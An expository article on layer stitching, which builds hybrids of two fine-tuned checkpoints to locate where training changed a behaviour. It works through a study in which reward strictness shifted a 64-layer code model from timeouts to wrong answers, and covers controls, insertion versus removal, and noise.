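# Layer stitching as a causal test: locating a behaviour change with hybrids of two fine-tuned models

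## How a hybrid of two checkpoints is built and read

Layer stitching is a way to find which layers of a neural network carry a difference in behaviour. An experimenter takes two versions of one language model that behave differently after different training, builds a hybrid with some layers from one version and the rest from the other, and measures how the hybrid behaves. If it behaves like the version that supplied its middle layers, those layers are a good candidate for where training made the difference. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to a code model that had learned to write slow programs under a lax reward. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied it to assistants that are worse at telling human-written from machine-written text than the base models they were trained from.

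Hybrids need no training, only test runs to see whether swapping particular layers changes the behaviour. The results look simple, but their meaning depends on how the experimenter built the hybrid and which other hybrids they left untested.

### Layers, weights and checkpoints

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in a small model with three billion parameters and 64 in the code model with 32 billion. A layer has two parts. Attention lets each token position take in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on every position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable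 Multilingual Safety*, write the step from layer k to the next as

h(k+1) = h(k) + Attnₖ(h(k)) + MLPₖ(h(k))

where h(k) is the state that enters layer k. (In many models the MLP reads the state after attention has added its share, which makes no difference to the argument.) The running total h is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, and a layer has no other way of passing its work on to the layers above. After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the stream and an output head turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

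The numbers that determine all these operations are the model's weights, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then train it further with some or all of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model imitates example answers. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers which one people or other models prefer. In RL, it tries things out, and a reward reinforces what scored well. These stages normally leave the architecture unchanged, so two checkpoints from the same lineage have the same layers in the same order but different weights. The two checkpoints being compared are called the endpoints.

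The layers where the two checkpoints' weights differ most need not be the layers where training changed the behaviour. Suppose training alters a weight matrix W by an amount ΔW. For an incoming state h, the matrix's output changes by ΔW·h, which can be close to zero even for a large ΔW if the states that occur in practice hardly point in the altered directions. A change that does reach the residual stream may still have no effect because no later layer uses it. A tiny change can also be enough to switch the model's choice between two tokens with almost equal scores. In the 64-layer code model, Zheng and colleagues found that layers 2 to 63 had all changed by about the same amount, although tests with hybrids located the change in behaviour in the middle of the stack.

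Comparing internal states instead of weights does not solve the problem either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose states had drifted furthest from the original's at the third-to-last layer. This result hardly changed when the prompts were paraphrased or the fine-tuning was repeated with other random seeds (correlations of .99 in both cases), but the paper still classes it as correlational. Even a perfectly stable measurement may not show what the answer depends on, and finding that out requires changing the layer and checking whether the answer changes.

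### The sweep and the block swap

One endpoint is the recipient R and the other is the donor D. Each has n layers, numbered from 0 at the input to n−1 at the output. For a set of layers S, the hybrid H(S) has the donor's weights in those layers and the recipient's weights in all others. H(∅) is therefore R, and the hybrid with every layer from the donor is D.

A cutpoint sweep uses hybrids with a single cut, at position k, and moves the cut through the stack:

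From the bottom: H({0, …, k−1}) for k = 0, 1, …, n

From the top: H({k, …, n−1}) for k = n, n−1, …, 0

The sweep from the bottom replaces the recipient's layers with the donor's one at a time, starting at the input. The curve of behaviour against k goes from R's level to D's, and it is steepest at the layers whose replacement changed the behaviour most. The sweep from the top starts at the output instead. At any given k, each of the two hybrids has exactly the donor layers that the other lacks.

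A block swap replaces one contiguous range and leaves the recipient's layers in place on both sides:

Block swap: H({a, …, b}) with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ n−1

The reverse swap puts R's layers a to b into D, which gives H(S) with S containing every layer except a to b. Engineers also use such swaps to combine skills from two models, as Shin and Hwang do with safety training across languages, but they want a hybrid they can use and don't need to know why it works.

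The exchanged units can be smaller than whole layers. Laubrock also exchanged only the attention parts or only the feed-forward parts, and *Weight Patching* (2026) uses units as small as single attention heads and MLP neurons. The formulas stay the same, with S as a set of these smaller parts.

### From image networks to checkpoints of one model

Stitching began as a way to test whether separately trained image classifiers had learned the same visual information. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, AlexNet, and named the results "Franken-CNNs". When the halves were joined directly, the error was above 99%. With a small trained layer of linear filters between the halves, a hybrid cut after the first convolutional layer matched AlexNet's own error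 of 43%. For a cut after the fifth, the error was 50% if the lower half came from a network trained on the same images, and 65% if it came from one trained on photographs of places.

Direct joining fails because nothing fixes the order of the neurons. Two networks can compute the same features and keep them in different channels, so that the upper half finds an edge detector where it expects a patch of colour. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the repair into a definition. Take a network A, a representation r from the lower layers of some other network, and a family of simple connecting layers s. The stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

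minₛ Loss(A above ℓ ∘ s ∘ r) − Loss(A)

or in words, what A loses when r replaces its first ℓ layers and the best available connector translates between them. The connector has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained random network and found a high penalty, above all at later layers. Trained networks that differed only in their random starting point could be stitched at every layer with little loss, a property they named stitching connectivity. They also stressed that the measure is asymmetric: r may stand in for A's lower layers where A's could not stand in for r. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) accordingly asks for two good connectors, one each way, before it counts two representations as functionally similar.

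This line of work is still active and is still applied mainly to image classification, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). Connectors now join networks that are less alike. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, fed the output of ResNet-50's early layers into the late layers of Swin-Tiny, which has a very different design, and nearly matched the original networks' accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BioX-Bridge*, connected models for different body signals, such as heart and brain recordings. *KLAS* (2026) stitches networks to trade accuracy against the amount of computation.

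The connector has become the weak point of stitching as a scientific method. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the large vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after layer 2. The hybrid reached 25.1% accuracy when they trained the connector on the task alone, and 51.7% when they first trained it to reproduce the target model's final features. A stitch can therefore fail because the connector was badly trained. It can also succeed partly because the connector itself improves performance. To check for this, the researchers use a self-stitch control, inserting the same trainable layer into a single model and measuring how much it adds on its own.

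Checkpoints with a common ancestor usually don't need a connector. Fine-tuning changes the ancestor's weights comparatively little, so a given channel of the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by fitting the best rotation from one model's coordinates to the other's. If the coordinates had diverged, the rotation should have changed the results, but the study's main measurement only moved from 1.609 to 1.615 logits.

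In the older work, which used a connector, the finding was that the hybrid functioned. When two checkpoints of one lineage are joined without a connector, a functioning hybrid is only the precondition, and the finding is which checkpoint's behaviour it shows. Because nothing is trained after the layers are joined, that behaviour comes from the two sets of weights and how they interact.

### Choices in the construction

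The embedding table, the final normalization and the output head belong to no numbered layer, so the experimenter has to choose which checkpoint to take them from. Laubrock takes the embeddings from the checkpoint that supplies the lower layers, and the normalization and head from the one that supplies the upper layers. Under this rule the two extreme cuts are not quite the endpoints. At k = 0 the hybrid is one checkpoint with the other's embeddings, and at k = n it is one checkpoint with the other's normalization and head. Comparing these hybrids with the endpoints shows how much of the difference between the checkpoints lies outside the layers. Laubrock measured d′, which expresses how well a model's answers separate two classes of text, with 0 for chance. In 15 of 16 cases the extreme hybrids came within 0.05 of the matching endpoint, and the largest discrepancy was 0.12. If the discrepancy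 had been large, an effect of the embeddings or the head would have looked like an effect of the first or last layers.

Zhou instead uses the fine-tuned model's normalization and head for every combination of lower and upper layers, so this readout cannot contribute to any difference between the combinations. A second pass with the base model's readout gave 1.704 logits, compared with 1.680 in the first. Either convention is defensible, but experimenters should state which one they used and try the other.

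The prompt format also has to be controlled. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, with special markers around each turn, while base models have not been trained to handle one. A hybrid of the two can take only one format. If each endpoint gets its own, the gap between them mixes the effects of training and format, and no arrangement of layers will reproduce it cleanly. Laubrock therefore compares checkpoints on the same plain prompt and marks comparisons across formats as confounded.

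Reusing a saved attention cache can also cause an error. A model that writes token by token saves its attention keys and values, the intermediate results that later positions use to draw on earlier ones, to avoid recomputing them. Each layer's keys and values depend on the states that reached it. If an experimenter pastes a cache from an endpoint's run into a hybrid, the upper layers use keys and values that the hybrid never computed. Zhou discards the cache and runs each combination over the whole text, so the upper layers compute their own keys and values. A hybrid saved as an ordinary checkpoint and started with an empty cache avoids the problem automatically.

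The code that builds the hybrids should pass a null test before its results count. Zhou used the same code to feed a model's own state back into itself, and the logits exactly matched those of the untouched model. Hardware can also cause small numerical differences. Laubrock saw scores shift by up to 0.10 nats (natural-log units of probability) between two types of graphics card, so compared every run only with endpoints measured on the same hardware.

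Finally, a hybrid can pass all of these checks and still be damaged. If its two halves fit together badly, it may lose a skill regardless of where training put that skill. Laubrock checks each hybrid's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and tests the same cuts on a control task that both endpoints handle alike. A cut that disrupts the control task has damaged more than the skill being studied.

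### A single cut is a complete activation patch

Activation patching replaces a model's internal states without changing its weights. In the common version, a researcher runs one model on two prompts, copies chosen states from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match the run the states came from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term for a set of such causal interventions. The copied states can also come from a different checkpoint run on the same prompt, which makes the experiment similar to layer stitching.

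Write Lower_D(x) for the residual stream that D's embeddings and layers 0 to k−1 produce from a text x, at all token positions. Write Upper_R(h) for the output that R's layers from k upward, with its normalization and head, produce from a stream h. The single-cut hybrid computes

Upper_R(Lower_D(x))

Activation patching can produce the same output with both checkpoints left whole. We run D on x and save the residual stream entering layer k at every position. We then run R on the same x up to that boundary, replace its stream with the saved one, and let R continue. R's upper layers receive Lower_D(x), so the output is again Upper_R(Lower_D(x)). The two procedures agree exactly because only the residual stream crosses the boundary. Laubrock describes stitching without a connector as the special case of activation patching in which the full stream is replaced at all positions. During generation,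 the procedures remain equivalent as long as D's lower layers also process each new token.

A patch "at layer 20" therefore brings in the combined effect of D's embeddings and all its layers up to that point. If the patch changes the answer, the cause may lie in any of them, and layer 20 itself may have contributed nothing.

Patching and stitching differ for anything other than a full single cut. Patching can be limited to selected positions, such as the tokens of the question, so it can locate a change within the prompt. Hybrids of whole layers have no equivalent, because weights apply to every position alike. Swapping a block of layers also differs from copying donor states. The donor's block takes its input from the recipient's lower layers and passes its output to the recipient's upper layers, and it was trained with neither. A block swap therefore has two seams, while the sweep has one.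 *Weight Patching* argues for intervening on weights because a base model and its fine-tuned version ultimately differ in their parameters. Differences in states can come from anything upstream, so only a weight swap tests whether a part is a source of the change.

### The transferred share

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, and most readers want to know how much of the difference came across. If y is the measured behaviour, the transferred share of a hybrid is

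T(S) = [y(H(S)) − y(R)] / [y(D) − y(R)]

A share of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the hybrid reached the donor's level. Laubrock reports patching results this way and notes that values above 100% or below 0% occur. A hybrid with such a value is an overshoot, meaning it lies outside the range of its two endpoints.

Shares are unreliable when the gap between the two endpoints is small. With 200 test problems, a failure rate near 20% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, which is about 14% of a 20-point gap but more than half of a 5-point gap. Shares are also unreliable at the limits of a scale. Laubrock points out that when an endpoint already has the highest possible score, the shares are compressed and a small disruption does not show.

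### Inserting a block and removing it

"The middle layers carry the change" can mean that putting the donor's middle layers into the recipient produces the new behaviour, or that taking them out of the donor eliminates it. Insertion tests whether a block M is sufficient, and its result is T(M) in the notation above. Removal tests whether M is necessary, and the resulting loss is 1 − T(all layers except M). The two tests use different hybrids, and neither result follows from the other.

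A made-up model with three blocks shows how far they can diverge. Let E, M and L stand for the early, middle and late layers, each 1 if the block comes from the donor and 0 if it comes from the recipient. Let the failure rate, in percent, be

10 + 2E + 12M + 6EM

The recipient fails on 10% of problems and the donor on 30%, so the gap is 20 points. The late block has no effect at all. The last term applies only when the early and middle blocks both come from the donor. There are eight possible models:

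| Blocks from the donor | Failure rate | Transferred share | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0% | start of both sweeps |
| E | 12% | 10% | sweep from the bottom |
| E, M | 30% | 100% | sweep from the bottom |
| L | 10% | 0% | sweep from the top |
| M, L | 22% | 60% | sweep from the top |
| M | 22% | 60% | block swap into the recipient |
| E, L | 12% | 10% | block swap into the donor |
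| E, M, L | 30% | 100% | end of both sweeps |

Swapping from the bottom gives 10, 12, 30, 30, so an experimenter who ran only this sweep would credit the middle block with 18 of the 20 points. Swapping from the top gives 10, 10, 22, 30, where the middle block adds 12 points and the early block adds 8. Both sweeps are correct, but they add the blocks in a different order, and whichever of the early and middle blocks is added later is also credited with the pair's joint effect.

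Swapping individual blocks, which involves no ordering, produces the same disagreement. Inserting M alone closes 60% of the gap, while removing M alone takes the donor from 30% to 12%, a loss of 90% of the gap. For the early block, insertion closes 10% and removal loses 40%. An experimenter who only inserted blocks would therefore call the early layers nearly irrelevant and miss that, when measured by removal, they account for a good part of the behaviour.

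This is also why the shares need not sum to 100%. The three insertion shares sum to 10 + 60 + 0 = 70%, and the three removal losses sum to 40 + 90 + 0 = 130%. The missing 30% and the surplus 30% are the same 6 points, which appear only when the donor supplies both the early block and M. These points are the interaction, the amount by which the effect of swapping one part depends on which endpoint supplies the other. Measuring it takes four models. M adds 30 − 12 = 18 points when the early block comes from the donor and 22 − 10 = 12 when it does not, and the difference is 6. (Zhou's 1.680 logits are an interaction of this kind, between earlier and later layers.) The steps within a single sweep always sum to 100%, however strong the interaction is, because they lead from one endpoint to the other.

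More extreme cases are possible. If the failure rate is 10 + 20EM, inserting either block alone does nothing, and removing either eliminates the effect. If it is 10 + 20(E + M − EM), either block alone produces the full effect, so removing only one changes nothing. In this second case, a researcher who only removed blocks one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If the example's failure rates are converted to log-odds, a scale many statistical models use, inserting M moves 69% of the gap and removing it loses 85%. The difference between the two directions shrinks by about half, although the models and their failures are the same. The exact percentage for a block therefore depends on the direction and the scale as well as the block.

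The distinction comes from activation patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for restoring good states in a corrupted run, which tests sufficiency, and "noising" for spoiling states in a good run, which tests necessity. In their worked example, a neuron in the second layer depends on an attention head in the first layer and on the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace". Spoiling any of these breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone repairs it because the neuron's state already includes the results of the earlier computation. A late layer's weights don't include the results of the donor's earlier layers, so in a hybrid the layer receives the recipient's residual stream as input. A late block can therefore look sufficient under activation patching but fail when only its weights are moved.

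*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a part of a model "the mechanism" because changing it changed the behaviour. Such an experiment shows that changing the part is enough to change the behaviour, on average over the inputs tested, but changing other parts might work equally well. The paper recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards closing this gap between evidence and claim, and some studies of checkpoints do. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which studies how models revise their own text, restores base weights in an instruction-tuned model and also grafts instruction-tuned weights into the base model.

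### How many hybrids there are

Each layer of a 64-layer model can come from either endpoint, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible models, about 18 billion billion. Restricting the donor's layers to one contiguous block leaves 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080. Allowing only a single cut, with either model supplying the lower layers, leaves 126, excluding the endpoints. Each hybrid needs its own evaluation, which for a code model means having it write programs for a whole benchmark and running them.

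Smaller models and quicker tests make it possible to try more hybrids. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) taught a 28-layer model to translate strings of characters in five steps, each with its own table of rules. The prompt included the tables at first, and the researchers gradually removed them until the model had memorised them. They then put every contiguous range of the trained layers into the earlier version of the model, 406 ranges by the same formula, and tested which ones made up for a missing table. For each table a few layers were enough, and the groups for different tables did not overlap. This is strong evidence that those layers are sufficient, but the 406 hybrids include few tests of whether they are necessary, because removing an interior block leaves donor layers on both sides of it, which do not form a contiguous range.

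For the 64-layer code model, Zheng and colleagues built 12 hybrids, eight by cutting at layers 16, 24, 32 and 48 in both directions and four by swapping two middle blocks each way. The four cuts divide the stack into five segments, which reduces the possible combinations from 2⁶⁴ to 32, including the two original checkpoints. The study ran 14 of these, the 12 hybrids and the two originals. Effects within a segment can't be separated this way, so if the first segment after the cut at layer 16 matters, an effect of layer 17 would look the same as one of layer 23.

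## Slow but correct code: locating a reward-driven change in a 64-layer model

A competitive-programming problem has hidden tests and limits on time and memory. A program can fail by giving a wrong answer or by computing the right one too slowly. Zheng and colleagues trained several copies of one code model with rewards that varied in their tolerance of slow programs. The level of tolerance hardly changed how often the copies failed, but it affected the type of failure. The researchers used hybrids to find the layers responsible for this change.

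### One starting point, different rewards

During RL the model writes a program y, a sandbox runs it on the tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. The researchers varied how many of the tests counted:

Rₖ(y) = 1 if y passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, otherwise 0

They trained one run for each k from 2 to 6, and another on the full test suite, written k = ∞. With k = 2, only inputs of fewer than 100 characters count, and brute force is often good enough for those. The full suite adds inputs so large that brute force runs out of time.

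They did this in three settings. In pure reasoning, the model thinks once and then writes its program. In tool use, it can call a Python interpreter up to six times. In agentic coding, it works in a terminal. Within each setting, all runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems and training configuration, so the threshold k was the only deliberate difference.

The researchers tested every checkpoint with the full suite on the 123 hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Stricter training led to fewer timeouts (which here include programs that ran out of memory) and more wrong answers, while the share of correct programs stayed nearly the same. The same shift happened within individual problems. In pure reasoning, 43.7% of the timeouts under the laxest reward became wrong answers under the strictest. Strict training therefore did not produce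 a better model all round, even though any program that earns the strict reward also earns the lax one.

Two worked examples from the tool-use setting show what the models had learned. One problem asks where horizontal bars on a grid come to rest when they fall. Both models start with an efficient single pass through the bars, which gives the wrong result on the sample input. The lax model (k = 2) then switches to simulating the fall step by step. It solved the problem in all five attempts. The strict model (k = ∞) spends all six tool calls on variants of the single pass, and it failed all five attempts.

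The other problem asks for the largest palindrome with a given number of digits (up to 100,000) that is divisible by a given single-digit number. Both models start by counting down from the largest palindrome and find that this is too slow. The lax model submits the slow program anyway. The strict model switches to a method that tracks only remainders, which is fast enough, though it succeeded in only one of five attempts. In both problems, the reward had shaped what a model does when its plan fails.

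A program labelled "timeout" may also contain an undetected bug, because the grader runs the tests in order of size and stops at the first failure. Zheng and colleagues therefore reran these programs with more time and asked a strong language model to judge those that still did not finish. In tool use, this moved 5.0% of the laxest model's timeouts and 22.5% of the strictest model's to the wrong-answer group. The trade-off remains after this correction, and the gap in genuine timeouts is, if anything, wider.

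### Why a flat solve rate helps

Suppose one endpoint were simply better at programming than the other, and a hybrid scored halfway between them. We couldn't tell from the score alone whether the hybrid had gained half of the donor's skill, or had gained all of it but lost some because its parts fit together badly.

With this pair of models, the solve rate can distinguish damage from a transfer of behaviour. A damaged hybrid should solve fewer problems. A hybrid that has only taken on the donor's behaviour should solve as many problems as before but trade one kind of failure for the other, so the number of timeouts measures what the swap transferred.

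Every program is either correct, timed out, wrong or unreadable, so the four shares add up to 100%. If the shares of correct and unreadable programs stay constant, any fall in timeouts means an equal rise in wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues plot both kinds of failure for their hybrids, but the two curves largely show the same result.

Models with the same solve rate can also solve different problems. The researchers made a series of weighted averages of the two endpoints, including some that went past either end. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved by every model in the series, 28.5% by none, and the other 47.2% by only some. A hybrid could therefore have exactly as many timeouts as its recipient, but on different problems.

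All 12 hybrids solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of attempts, a span of 4.6 points. In the same study, an ordinary tool-use model scored 34.6%, give or take 1.3 points, over its last three evaluations. Twelve results with that much chance variation would typically span a little over 4 points, so there is no sign that stitching damaged the hybrids.

These solve rates are also the best clue to how the test was run, because the appendix on stitching doesn't give the coding setting or the number of attempts per problem. Pure reasoning is unlikely, since an ordinary model solves only 29.2% in that setting. Tool use fits the rates well, and the study's main experiment on averaging weights uses tool-use checkpoints. The worked examples have five attempts per problem, which would make 615 programs per hybrid for 123 problems. Agentic coding is still possible, but the researchers also evaluated it with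 five attempts, so the total would be the same.

### The weights changed almost everywhere

Before they built any hybrids, the researchers compared the weights directly. For each weight matrix they took the difference between the strict and the lax checkpoint and split it into simple components by singular value decomposition:

δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the incoming state (v) and writes to one direction in the output (u). The number σ gives its strength, and the components come in order from strongest to weakest. If training had made one neat adjustment, a few components would account for nearly all of δ. The share that the first m components explain is

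(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For the first 10 components, this share was only 10 to 19%, depending on the layer. Even the strongest fifth of all components explained at most 80% for any type of matrix. The differences in the attention matrices were somewhat more concentrated than those in the MLP matrices, but neither were close to being confined to a few components.

The change was also spread evenly over the depth of the model. The researchers added up the squared differences in each layer and divided by the total for all 64 layers, so a perfectly even spread would give each layer 1/64, or 1.56%. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to this value, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Layers 0 and 1 had changed markedly less.

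A broad change in the weights can still have a narrow effect, even within a single matrix. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test of this for the weight update produced by RL training. The test keeps only the strongest component of each matrix's update and scales it up to the size of the whole update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a base model with only this enlarged component added to each matrix reasons almost as well as the fully trained model, and adding more components makes little difference.

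If the first 10 components of the code model's δ explain 10 to 19%, the strongest explains at least 1% and at most 19%, so the test would have to enlarge it by a factor of between about 2.3 (1/√0.19) and 10 (1/√0.01). A success would show that this direction can produce the behaviour when amplified, but not that it does so at its natural strength. Zheng and colleagues tested whole layers and did not try this on δ, so how many directions produce the shift towards or away from timeouts is still unknown.

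### Where the hybrids changed their behaviour

The sweep used cuts at layers 16, 24, 32 and 48. With a cut at 16 or 48, every hybrid had a timeout count within 6 of one endpoint's or the other's, whichever checkpoint supplied the lower layers. The transition happened between layers 16 and 48.

The block swaps then tested the middle layers. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 produced the whole difference in timeouts or slightly more. Exchanging only layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the model, produced roughly half the difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the first and last quarters of the layers are "nearly inert".

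The design supports this conclusion better than their description of it suggests. If we divide the stack into a first quarter, a middle half and a last quarter, there are eight ways to fill the three parts from two checkpoints. All eight are among the models they tested:

| Layers 0–15 | Layers 16–47 | Layers 48–63 | How the model arises | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lax | lax | lax | original | lax level |
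| strict | lax | lax | cut at 16 | within 6 of the lax level |
| lax | lax | strict | cut at 48, reversed | within 6 of the lax level |
| strict | lax | strict | lax middle in the strict model | about the lax level |
| lax | strict | lax | strict middle in the lax model | about the strict level |
| strict | strict | lax | cut at 48 | within 6 of the strict level |
| lax | strict | strict | cut at 16, reversed | within 6 of the strict level |
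| strict | strict | strict | original | strict level |

The level follows the middle column in every row. The strict middle is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the strict level. Because the table covers every combination, a strong interaction between the middle and the edges is unlikely.

The fourth row shows that the two edges have little effect on the behaviour even when swapped together. The paper does not present a swap of both edges, but putting the lax middle into the strict model gives the same hybrid as putting both strict edges into the lax model, and this hybrid times out about as often as the lax model.

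The same row also controls for size. Together, the two edges contain 32 layers, as many as the middle, and account for nearly half of the total squared change in the weights. If the number of timeouts depended only on how much of the other checkpoint's weights a hybrid contains, swapping both edges should have moved it about halfway to the other checkpoint's number.

The result for layers 24 to 31 is harder to compare because the researchers swapped no other block of eight layers. These eight carried about 50% of the effect. They would carry 12.5% if the effect were uniform over all 64 layers, and 25% if it were uniform over the middle half. The other 24 middle layers share the other 50%, so the average effect per layer is about three times as strong in layers 24 to 31 as in the rest of the middle. The sweep does give a value for layers 16 to 23, which is the difference between the results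 for the cuts at 16 and 24, but it gives only a combined value for layers 32 to 47, which could hide a second strong block. The researchers also didn't swap a random selection of layers from across the stack, a control that researchers have used in other experiments.

Effects within an edge could also cancel out. If the strict version of layers 0 to 7 removed 15 timeouts and the strict version of layers 8 to 15 added 15, swapping all 16 layers would leave the number of timeouts unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect this, and cutting at 8 and 56 would test it. The appendix also does not mention which checkpoint supplied the embeddings and the output head, but if either had a large effect, it should have shown up at the edges.

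### How much is six timeouts?

The paper gives no error bars for the hybrids, so readers have to estimate for themselves whether 6 timeouts is a small number. It is 1 percentage point if the total is 615 programs, but nearly 5 if each model had only one attempt per problem.

Some variation is unavoidable because a language model gives different answers to the same question when it runs again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. From comparisons of many pairs of models, he derives a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models that each answer the same N questions once:

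SE ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the rate being measured. The rule is for accuracy, but a timeout is a yes-or-no outcome too. If a fifth of the programs time out, 123 problems give a standard error of 3.6 points. Five attempts per problem reduce the prediction noise. If all of the noise is of this kind, the standard error falls to 3.6/√5 = 1.6 points, or about 10 timeouts in 615.

A difference of fewer than 6 is therefore well within the noise for a single comparison. We would expect a difference this small if the edge layers had no effect, but a modest effect could also produce it. All four of these differences were below 6, which would be somewhat unlikely with a standard error of 10, so the real noise may be lower. Wang expects less noise between models this similar.

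The eight models in the table allow a better estimate. The effect of the first quarter, for example, is the average of four comparisons, one for each way of filling the other two parts. Averaging four independent comparisons halves the standard error to about 5 timeouts. An effect of 10 timeouts from either edge would still be compatible with the results. How serious that is depends on the gap between the endpoints, and if the gap were 60 timeouts, 10 would be a sixth of it.

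On the same assumptions, the share of the gap due to layers 24 to 31 is known only roughly. The estimate is 30 out of 60, and a margin of two standard errors runs from 10 to 50, or from a sixth to five sixths of the gap, although the swap in the opposite direction narrows this range somewhat. Even the lower end is more than the 12.5% that an even distribution would give these layers. It is safe to conclude from the experiment that the middle layers account for far more of the gap than the edges, but the figure of half for these eight layers is a first estimate, and measuring their share would take more attempts per problem.

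### Siblings, and the noise between them

The two endpoints were trained separately from the same SFT checkpoint. Many other comparisons are between a model and one trained from it, such as a base model and its assistant, and they answer a different question.

A rough way to see this is to divide what each RL run did to the weights into three parts: changes that both runs made, changes due to the particular reward, and random changes that would come out differently if the run were repeated. The difference between the siblings is then

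θ(strict) − θ(lax) = [reward(strict) − reward(lax)] + [random(strict) − random(lax)]

The great advantage of comparing siblings is that whatever their training runs have in common cancels out. Both code models learned to use the tools and to solve contest problems, so neither skill gets in the way when we look for the effect of the reward. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses the same idea to control behaviour. It fine-tunes a model once towards a behaviour and once towards the opposite, subtracts one weight change from the other, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken the behaviour in a model.

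The random parts do not cancel. If they are independent, their squared sizes add, so the difference between siblings contains the noise of two runs, while the difference between parent and child contains the noise of one. The weights that RL changes are not entirely random. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that runs with different random seeds updated sets of weights that overlapped well above chance. But the overlap was only partial, and two runs can update the same weight by different amounts.

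This could explain why the weights differ in every layer while the change in behaviour depends on the middle ones. The reward may have made a compact change in the middle layers, and the noise of two runs of several thousand steps may have covered it with small differences everywhere. The total difference would then be spread evenly over the layers and over many components, as the researchers found. It is equally possible that the reward changed all the layers and that only the changes in the middle affected timeouts. A control pair trained with the same reward but different seeds would help to decide between these explanations. If their weights differed about as much and as evenly as those of the strict and lax models, most of δ would be noise.

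The difference in behaviour itself is unlikely to be noise. At step 400 of training, the six runs with different thresholds still behaved alike. By step 3,600 they had spread out in the order of their thresholds, and the same trade-off appeared in all three coding settings. The location could still be due to chance, because all 12 hybrids come from one pair of runs. Another pair might have learned the same habits in layers 32 to 47, for example, with little contribution from layers 24 to 31. The only way to find out is to stitch a second pair.

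Zheng and colleagues also trained a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which showed the same trade-off between timeouts and wrong answers even on problems of medium difficulty. They stitched only the large model, so it is unknown whether the decisive layers would also be in the middle half of a model of another size and family.

Layers that seem "inert" in these hybrids may still have changed during RL, because swapping layers between siblings doesn't reveal changes that both runs made in the same way. For instance, RL may have made the first 16 layers of both models much better at reading the interpreter's output, in which case exchanging those layers would have no effect. The experiment can therefore show where the two rewards led to different habits, but not where RL made the model a better programmer. One could test the latter by putting the SFT parent's edge layers into one of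 the RL models and seeing whether its solve rate falls.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, ran this second kind of comparison on models that answer questions about images. They divided the layers into thirds and transplanted thirds from the RL-trained model into its SFT parent. Layers from the middle and late thirds improved the parent's reasoning and its ability to connect reasoning with what is in the image. They also repeated the RL training with the weights of one third frozen. Freezing the middle or late third removed most of the gain from RL, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect.

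Both studies found that the early layers contribute little, but their results for the late layers seem to conflict. Part of the conflict may come from how they divide the layers. The last third of a 64-layer model would begin at about layer 43, but Zheng and colleagues extend the middle group to layer 47, so a change in layers 43 to 47 would be labelled differently in the two studies. The tasks also differ, and comparing a parent with its child includes all the improvements that cancel out between siblings.

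Freezing also differs from swapping as a test. Swapping removes a change after the rest of the model has been trained with it, whereas freezing a region from the start lets the other layers compensate throughout training. If the gain still disappears, the frozen region was hard to replace. Zheng and colleagues propose freezing layers as a next step for the code model, hoping to get a more localized change. Freezing layers 0 to 15 and 48 to 63 in both runs would show whether the two rewards can produce the same trade-off through the middle layers alone. Freezing layers 16 to 47 instead would show whether the outer layers can produce the trade-off when the middle layers cannot change.

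## Judging authorship and negated statements: early layers in one task, middle layers in another

The experiment on the code model located one behaviour in one pair of checkpoints. Laubrock studied two behaviours in the same pair, then repeated the experiment with a second model family. SFT made both models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary, and much better at judging whether a sentence containing "not" is true. In hybrids, the early layers accounted for most of the decline in authorship judgments, and the middle layers accounted for most of the improvement on negated sentences.

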